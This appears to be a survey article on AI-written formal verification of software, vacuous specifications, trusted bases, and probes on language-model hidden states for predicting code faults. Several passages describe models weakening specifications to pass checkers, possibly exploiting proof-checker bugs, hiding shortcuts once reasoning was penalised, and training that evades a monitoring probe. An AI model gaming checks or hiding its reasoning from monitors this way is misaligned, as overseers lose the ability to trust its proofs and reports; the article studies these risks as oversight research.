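The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. But a run may also crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, in which case the theorem only limits what the program could have done by then, such as what it printed. A program that always crashed during start-up would therefore satisfy the theorem. An ordinary test complements the proof here, because starting the program successfully once rules out that possibility.

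A proof about source code relies on a model of the programming language and on a compiler that translates the code faithfully, and compilers have bugs. Verifying the compiled program removes both dependencies. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that programs in every language end up as the same kind of machine code, so one model of the machine can replace a separate model for each language.

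### Proving more than the absence of crashes

If line 5 of the six-line program were "s = s + 3", the program would never crash but would return the wrong answer for every n above 0. Several projects have therefore proved stronger properties than the absence of crashes.

A good example is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports that the AI had no special training in theorem proving. It converted the C library to Lean, passed the test suite and then proved that, for every piece of data d below 1 GiB and every compression level ℓ,

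decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

This is a strong result with a short statement, but it would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left the data unchanged. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't apply to a malformed file sent by an attacker. The test suite helps with compatibility by checking that the program matches existing zlib behaviour on particular files.

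In another part of Anthropic and Theorem's project, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. With this standard as the specification, code that leaves the data unchanged can no longer pass.

Cryptography needs even more specification, because someone has to define what counts as a secret and what an attacker can do. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, introduce AlphaProof Code, a system of Google DeepMind agents that verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. They count over three million lines of Lean proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The agents worked on a small compiled program that sets up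 one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, not on Signal's whole library, so the theorem does not cover group chats, for instance.

Verifying the machine code matters here because a programming mistake can make an implementation insecure even if the protocol's design is secure. De Moura describes a different approach to the same goal, called Signal Shot. The plan is to translate Signal's Rust source code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and prove that the translation meets its specification. The theorems should be more readable, but an overseer would have to trust both Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

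### Checking that the model matches the real program

A proof about a copy of a program is useful only if the copy behaves like the original. Andrews and Zhang (2026) dealt with this problem on a large scale in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython is the C program that runs almost all Python code, and Python has no other precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, line by line.

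One of these functions computes how many numbers are in a range. For a range that starts at 0, stops before 10 and goes up by 3, it calculates 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3, which is 4 (the numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9). The C code uses a type of number that wraps around to 0 past a limit of about 2⁶⁴, and the agent's Lean copy includes this wrapping. A careless copy would use ordinary whole numbers, which have no limit, and a proof about that copy could miss any fault that wrapping causes.

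Andrews and Zhang run each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compare the results before anyone tries to prove anything about the copy. A function counts as finished only after an agent that didn't write it has checked the work. By 9 November 2026 they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

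Amazon uses the same kind of comparison as a permanent test of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. de Moura's *Lean* describes a Lean model about a tenth the size of the Rust program that customers use. Every night, a test system sends around 100 million random requests to both and compares their answers. The Lean model takes 5 microseconds per request and the Rust program takes 7, so the nightly test needs about 20 minutes of computing. The team releases a version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

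Comparisons like these have the usual limits of testing, but they can measure how closely a copy matches the original. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved, using Verus, that it follows a formal account of how CPython behaves. The researchers then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, but on roughly 850 programs the interpreter differed from CPython despite the proof. OpenNET describes these as known edge cases.

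### Specifications that a verifier accepts but that mean little

Verifiers such as Verus check contracts of the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true afterwards. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates contracts written by language models, argues that a verifier's acceptance is not enough to judge them by. The six-line program passes several contracts that differ greatly in value:

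| P, assumed at the start | Q, required at the end | Does the six-line program pass? | What else passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 0 | result = 2n | Yes | Only programs that double n |
| n ≥ 0 | result ≥ n | Yes | A program that returns n |
| n > 5 and n < 0 | result = 7 | Yes | Every program |
| n ≥ 0 | result = 2n and result < 100 | No | No program |

(The table considers only programs that finish.)

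The contract "result ≥ n" is true but too weak. The next one assumes something impossible, so the verifier has no cases to check and accepts any program. The last is too strong. The verifier rejects every program, including the correct one, because 2n reaches 100 when n is 50. This mistake is the least dangerous because the failed proof reveals it.

*VerusEval* compares a model's contract with a trusted reference contract by checking which input-output pairs each accepts. A good contract accepts the same pairs as the reference. If it accepts extra pairs, it lets incorrect programs pass.

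In one of the paper's examples, the reference requires a function to return a list r that belongs to a collection S and has the minimum length. The model's contract required the minimum length but left out the condition that r belongs to S. If S contained the lists [4, 1] and [7, 2, 9], the right answer would be [4, 1], but the contract would also accept [0, 0]. Someone skimming the contract could easily miss the omission, because the condition it contains is correct.

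The comparison needs a reference contract, and in real projects there usually isn't one. If there were, nobody would need the model's version.

One kind of empty specification can be detected without a reference. Engineers who verify hardware call a property *vacuous* if it holds for a reason that makes part of it irrelevant. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system with no requests satisfies this property, so the part about grants has no effect.

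The test is to swap the suspicious part for something always true, then for something always false, and run the verifier both times. Write φ for the whole property, ψ for the part, and M for the system. Then ψ has no effect if

M satisfies φ with ψ replaced by *true* exactly when M satisfies φ with ψ replaced by *false*.

Replacing "a grant follows" with *false* turns the example into "every request is followed by something impossible", which can hold only if there are no requests. If the verifier still accepts it, the original property was vacuous. The test requires a modest number of extra verifier runs, proportional to the size of the property.

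*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues and notes that commercial tools now run such tests routinely. However, it finds no equivalent for the checks people write by hand to decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. A test suite that never runs the new code will pass, and no standard tool warns about it.

A vacuity test wouldn't have caught the missing condition on S either, because every part of that contract had an effect. A rougher method is to introduce a mistake into the program, such as making it return a list of zeros, and see whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the contract is too weak to exclude that mistake. This method can expose particular weaknesses but can't show that none are left.

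The danger grows when the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof. Weakening the specification is then often the easiest way to pass the checker, and a model may do it without intending to deceive, because the weaker version was the first that worked. Keles points out that people once had good reason to assume a verified system had a meaningful specification, since the proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them, and reviewers examined them closely. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the world's software by 10 and its "formally verified" software by perhaps 1,000, far more than the same reviewers could examine.

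### Bugs found in verified software

Verified software can also contain bugs unrelated to an empty specification. After lean-zip's release, the blog kirancodes.me described the results of fuzzing it. The most serious bug was a buffer overflow, the kind of memory error that verification is supposed to prevent. The faulty code was not in lean-zip but in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the runtime worked.

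That distinction matters little to users under attack, because they run lean-zip and the runtime together and an attacker can exploit a fault in either. The finding suggests that, once a proof exists, testing should focus on the parts the proof assumes are correct. Fixing the runtime also benefits every other Lean program.

A more contentious audit concerned Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified cryptographic software. In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities across three of Cryspen's libraries. Its *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes one in detail. Two parties can agree on a shared secret by each combining their own private number with a value the other sends. For a few special values, the result is zero whatever the private number is, so an attacker who sends one knows the secret in advance. The relevant standard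 requires software to check for an all-zero result and stop if it finds one, but Cryspen's hpke-rs library omitted the check.

A proof that the arithmetic is right would not have exposed this fault, because zero is the right result. The code that used the result lacked a check. The other findings included a possible reuse of a *nonce*, a number that an encryption method must use only once. This too can be a fault in how one piece of code calls another.

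The two companies disagree about much of what happened. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) accuses Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and blocking its account, and reports that Cryspen accused it of bad faith. Cryspen also published a response about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software's posts give only its side of the dispute over conduct, but anyone can compare the code with the published standard to see the missing check.

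Both audits found faults at the edge of what had been proved, and neither found that a proof checker had accepted a false proof. This is encouraging evidence that the checkers are reliable, but two audits are a small sample, and the auditors mostly weren't examining the checkers.

### Does the difficulty just move to the specification?

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the difficult part of verifying software is now largely choosing what to formalise and prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the formal-methods firm Runtime Verification, were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find them.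 But they argue that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because the model chose what to formalise, how much detail to keep and which properties to prove.

The no-crash project is the best reply to this argument. Its specification is nearly the same for all 239 entry points, and the library developers had already written the test programs that complete it, so nobody needed to understand what each library was for. Assertions can also add stronger properties with no extra work. If a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that nothing changed, proving that the assertion never fails proves the same kind of equation as lean-zip's theorem.

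A proof of this kind is quite useful for a library that handles files from strangers, because memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a computer. It is much less useful for a payroll system, where the expensive mistakes produce wrong payments without a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Because the rules are implicit, somebody has to write them down before a prover can check that the software follows them.

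Some of the rules may be impossible to write down precisely. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job that engineers can specify, and a user interface to the car's seat, which has to suit people and has no formula for a good design. Parts of a user interface can still have provable properties, such as never losing what someone typed, but there is no theorem that it is pleasant to use.

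Even a good property may cover only part of what people want from software. One of Cedar's theorems is that it allows a request only if some rule explicitly permits it. This is the more important guarantee for security, but a version of Cedar that refused every request would also satisfy it. Customers also need permitted requests to go through, which is a separate theorem.

The reply also doesn't address the environment the program runs in. "Never crashes" takes one line to state, but a proof of it depends on a model of every instruction the program uses and of how Linux responds to its requests. For that reason, Keles thinks the trusted part of these binary proofs is still huge. Leip is more optimistic because once enough people have examined and tested the machine model, every later proof can use it, and the only new thing to read is the statement about the particular program. Both seem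 right. The model is large today, but the effort of checking it doesn't grow with the number of programs, while the effort of checking specifications does.

Keles proposes replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of which properties someone has proved about which program. By that standard, "Claude verified 123 libraries" would become "Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for a modelled RISC-V machine with one thread, exit normally on inputs under 64 MB". Someone deciding whether to rely on the libraries needs all of these details.

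### What an overseer still has to trust

The Ethereum Foundation's announcement about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, is unusually explicit about what the Lean proofs about SP1 depend on. It lists the official model of RISC-V, the software that translates both that model and SP1's own rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms the proofs use. It also lists Lean's runtime for cases where someone runs the Lean program, which was true of lean-zip but not SP1.

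Together with the other projects, this gives a fairly complete picture of the trusted base for an AI-written proof:

| What must be right | How it could fail | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem statement | It is too weak, or its assumptions are impossible | Read it, test it for vacuity, and try faulty programs against it |
| The model of the processor and operating system | The real machine behaves differently | Run the model and the machine on the same inputs |
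| Any translation into the proof language | The proof is about a different program | Compare the copy with the original, or verify the compiled program |
| The assumptions about use | Users run the program with threads, larger files or another processor | Compare the list of assumptions with the actual deployment |
| The proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Check the proof again with an independent checker |
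| The runtime and surrounding code | They contain bugs outside the theorem | Fuzz and review them as usual |
| The installed version | It differs from the version in the proof | Compare the two files |

Most of this is much shorter than the proofs, which an overseer never has to read. Anthropic has published previously private trusted components from its project and invited others to examine them.

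AI-written proofs add one concern about the checker. A mathematician proving a theorem has little reason to search for bugs in Lean, but a model that tries millions of variations until Lean accepts one might find a bug by chance and exploit it. Keles reports that people now raise this possibility whenever a new AI-written Lean proof appears, and that the stricter checking procedure in Lean's manual is becoming standard. De Moura points out that Lean also has several independent kernels, and a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each to pass them all.

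The table doesn't include the model that wrote each proof, because the proof checker examines only the finished text. According to their published accounts, none of these projects read the models' hidden states. The models worked from code, specifications and error messages. Internal tracking may have helped them find the proofs, but nobody measured whether it did.

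## Evidence on using hidden states to direct verification

A verifier could take readings directly from a model's hidden states, but as of December 2026 no published system appears to pass such readings to an analyser, a solver or a prover.

The most closely related work uses a learned score to guide the search for proofs. In *NanoProof* (2026), one component proposes the next step of a Lean proof, and a critic predicts how much work the current branch still needs. Lean still checks every step. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a similar scorer on pairs of proof attempts to learn which is more promising. Both scores concern the progress of a proof, not the values of a program's variables.

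*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a method that runs compilers, type checkers and tests while a model is still translating a program, and can make the model go back and rewrite a faulty part. A fixed controller determines when these tools run. A probe could trigger them instead, whenever it finds signs of a likely error in the model's hidden states.

Several 2026 studies use a model's hidden states to predict whether its code is correct. A verifier could use such predictions to choose what to check first.

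### Predicting whether code is correct

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) tested probes on four open models. Each model wrote 10,550 programs for LiveCodeBench, whose tasks come from coding contests, and 11,400 for BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calling software libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. The probes used the hidden states at one or two points in the response, such as the last token of the code, to predict whether the program was correct.

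| Model | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

(AUC for the best of six simple probes. Random scores give 0.5.)

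The simple probes did well on contest problems but much worse on library tasks, which are closer to everyday software. Probes that processed the whole program's hidden states rarely did better.

A probe can predict fairly well whether a model's code will pass before the model writes it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and removing its linear effect from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.84. The probe therefore detects more than prompt length, but it could still be detecting other signs that a task is hard.

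Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of the signal reflects the task. Besides the usual AUC over all programs, they calculated one that compares only programs written for the same task. Recognising hard tasks doesn't improve this second AUC, because task difficulty is the same for all the programs being compared.

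| Where the probe takes its reading | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same task | GPT-OSS, all programs | GPT-OSS, same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the task description | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| After a question asking whether the code is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the task description did as well across all programs as one given the code. It mostly detected which tasks the model tends to fail. GPT-OSS's hidden states did contain information about individual programs, since the probe at the end of the code scored 0.781 among programs for the same task. But when Campos and colleagues trained that probe on one programming language and tested it on another, its score fell to 0.623.

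None of this establishes that the models track execution. A probe that scores 0.89 before the program exists can't be reading the program's state.

### Asking the model instead

A simpler method is to show the model its program, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability the model assigns to "Yes". This needs no training data or access to hidden states. Campos and colleagues compared it with a probe that reads the hidden state at the same point.

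| Test | Qwen3-Coder, probe | Qwen3-Coder, probability of "Yes" | GPT-OSS, probe | GPT-OSS, probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as in training | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.696 |
| New language | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

On the kind of code the probe had trained on, it was clearly better than asking the model. Most of that advantage disappeared in a new language, where its remaining lead for Qwen3-Coder was not statistically significant. When the probe was trained on one benchmark and tested on another, asking the model was usually better. The probe scored 0.82 for Qwen3-Coder when transferred from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, which is about what the model's "Yes" probability achieves without training, although Klassert considers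 this transfer encouraging.

Letting GPT-OSS reason for about 1,100 tokens before answering raised the AUC of its "Yes" probability from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of 498 programs. Generating several programs and measuring the similarity of their hidden states helped little, and for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench it did no better than chance.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict when a model's own verdict on a program could be trusted. They used interventions to find six directions in the hidden state that controlled the verdict. Copying the values along those directions from one run into another made the second run adopt the first run's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions scored 0.728 in a new language, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe.

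The same method failed on GPT-OSS. At some layers, the copying changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58. So part of a hidden state can control a model's verdict while containing almost no information about whether that verdict is right. No method reliably predicted which verdicts were trustworthy on a new benchmark.

### Finding the faulty line

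A verifier would also benefit from knowing where in a program to look. Klassert trained probes to rank lines by how likely they were to be faulty. He labeled a line as faulty if a model changed it when repairing an incorrect program. In a manual check of 100 samples, nearly 90% of the labels matched the real location of the bug.

The probes worked best on programs already known to be incorrect. The table shows how often the highest-ranked lines included at least one faulty line.

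| | Qwen3-Coder, top line | Qwen3-Coder, top three | GPT-OSS, top line | GPT-OSS, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 62% | 81% | 49% | 71% |
| Random ranking | 38% | 59% | 19% | 38% |

Random ranking does so well for Qwen3-Coder because 42% of the lines in its incorrect programs counted as faulty. Some repairs rewrote more than they needed to. The results for GPT-OSS, where the share was 17%, better show what the probe adds. Klassert didn't compare the ranking with asking a model to point out the bug, which is what most developers would do.

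When correct programs were included, the probes still ranked lines fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.76, but they could not reliably classify individual lines as faulty or not. The best F1 score was 0.32, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged lines that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty lines that are flagged). A verifier could use the ranking to decide where to look first for a failing input, but it shouldn't skip a line because it ranks last.

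### What triage saves

Suppose a team has 1,000 functions, 100 of them faulty, and a probe flags 80 of the faulty ones and 180 of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the verifier can reach a verdict on every function it receives, checking the 260 flagged functions finds 80 faults. Checking 260 functions at random would find 26 on average, and the team would need to check about 800 that way to find 80.

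These invented numbers assume a good probe. If the scores of faulty and sound functions follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of faults with 20% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, close to the results on contest problems. With an AUC of 0.68, as Qwen3-Coder's probe had on library tasks, the team would have to check about 590 functions to find 80 faults. The team could also save less time than the number of skipped functions suggests, since code for hard tasks may take longer to verify.

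The 740 unflagged functions are still unverified. Their fault rate is 2.7%, compared with 10% for the whole set, but the team doesn't know which 20 are faulty. In a real project, it wouldn't know how many are faulty either. It could estimate the number by verifying a random sample, but even a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of the faulty functions.

This can also undermine the proofs of functions that pass. If the six-line program called bump and the probe failed to flag bump, the proof that the result is 2n would depend on a contract that bump breaks.

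### What a direct test would look like

For triage, a probe only has to indicate that something may be wrong. To help with the proof itself, it would have to recover a specific relation between variables, such as "s equals 2i".

The closest evidence comes from *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), which looked for *variable roles*, eleven categories from the psychology of programming that describe how a variable behaves over a whole run. A "stepper" goes through values that are predictable from the start, while a "gatherer" accumulates data. In the six-line program, i and s are both steppers. If line 5 added the next item of a list instead of 2, s would be a gatherer.

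The researchers tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on real code. Probes distinguished variables with a given role from similar variables without it with an AUC of about 0.91, and renaming the variables lowered this only slightly. The researchers then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the code's text. But when used for yes-or-no classification, the probes still classified the variable as having the role in 68% to 71% of the edited programs.

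Roles could narrow the search for an invariant, since two steppers that start together often have a simple linear relation. However, Vasson and colleagues labeled the roles using conventional static rules, so where those rules apply, a verifier could find the roles without a model.

A direct test of whether hidden states help with proofs could go as follows.

1. Collect loops with known invariants and set some aside for testing. Include loops that a strong verifier can't prove alone, and give the variables neutral names.
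2. Train probes to predict relations from the hidden states at the loop's condition. For two variables, a probe could predict the whole numbers a, b and c in a·i + b·s = c. For the six-line program, the right answer is a = 2, b = −1 and c = 0. Other probes could predict bounds such as i ≤ n.
3. Turn the most likely predictions into formulas and send them to a solver. *Loop Invariant Generation* already does this with invariants that a model writes as text. It asks the solver Z3 for a counterexample to any of the three invariant checks and accepts the invariant if none exists.
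4. Give the same loops and the same amount of computing to the verifier alone, to a model that writes invariants as text, and to a tool such as Daikon that infers them from real runs.
5. Train one more classifier to predict the same relations from the code's text, without any hidden states.
6. Count the completed proofs per unit of compute, and record which loops only one method could prove.

The predictions in step 3 don't all have to be right. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) uses a solver to build the invariant from the model's suggestions, and the number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the number of suggestions. One way to do this is to assume all the candidates, delete any that could be false when the loop starts or after another pass, and repeat with the rest. Given "s = 2i", "i ≤ n" and "s ≤ 6", this would delete "s ≤ 6" and keep the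 two that complete the proof.

The compute in step 6 should include training the probe and preparing its labels. Suppose this takes 100 hours, after which the probe leads to 50 proofs an hour, while written invariants lead to 30 an hour with no preparation. The probe would catch up only after 250 hours, when each method would have led to 7,500 proofs. A team that changed models before then would have gotten more proofs from written invariants.

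| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The probe leads to proofs that no other method finds | Hidden states contain useful relations that the model doesn't write down |
| The probe leads to the same proofs with less compute | Hidden states save time but don't extend what a verifier can prove |
| Written invariants lead to more proofs | A verifier should ask the model |
| Invariants from real runs do as well | Running the program supplies the same relations |
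| The text classifier does as well | The relations are recoverable from the code, so the probe isn't evidence of internal tracking |
| The probe rarely predicts a true relation | The model lacks the information, or the probe can't extract it |

Outperforming written invariants with the probe will probably be hard. A model can reason at length before it writes an invariant, whereas the probe can use only what the model computed while processing the code. Outsiders can also get written invariants from the strongest commercial models, whose hidden states they can't access. The probe is most likely to help with large numbers of simple loops, where a quick reading could replace hundreds of generated tokens, although conventional verifiers already handle such loops well.

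Even if the probe clearly did better, that wouldn't show that the model uses the relation when it writes code. Testing that would require an intervention.

### Training a model against its own probe

If a probe proves useful, developers may be tempted to train models to get lower fault scores from it, which could make its readings useless. A linear probe computes its fault score as w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and the probe's training sets w and b. Replacing h with h − cw, for a positive number c, lowers the score by c‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Training could teach a model to make that change for every program. If the later layers barely respond to this change, the model would write the same faulty code and the probe would flag less of it.

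Google described a comparable problem with written reasoning in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This is only an analogy, since Google's penalty applied to text and not to a probe. A model can leave a thought out of its text fairly easily, but it may need the corresponding information in its hidden states to do the task. Training might then move the information to directions the old probe doesn't read, where a newly trained probe could find it.

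Developers can unintentionally favour the kinds of fault that the probe misses if they discard every program it flags and train the next model on the rest.

In the triage example, suppose that after such training the probe flagged 30 of the 100 faulty functions instead of 80, still with 180 false alarms. It would flag 210 functions in total instead of 260, which would look like an improvement, but it would miss 70 faulty functions instead of 20. Verifying a random sample of unflagged functions after each round of training would help reveal the increase in missed faults. Decoded invariants carry less risk because the solver would still reject false ones. The team would lose only the proofs that the probe no longer helped to find.
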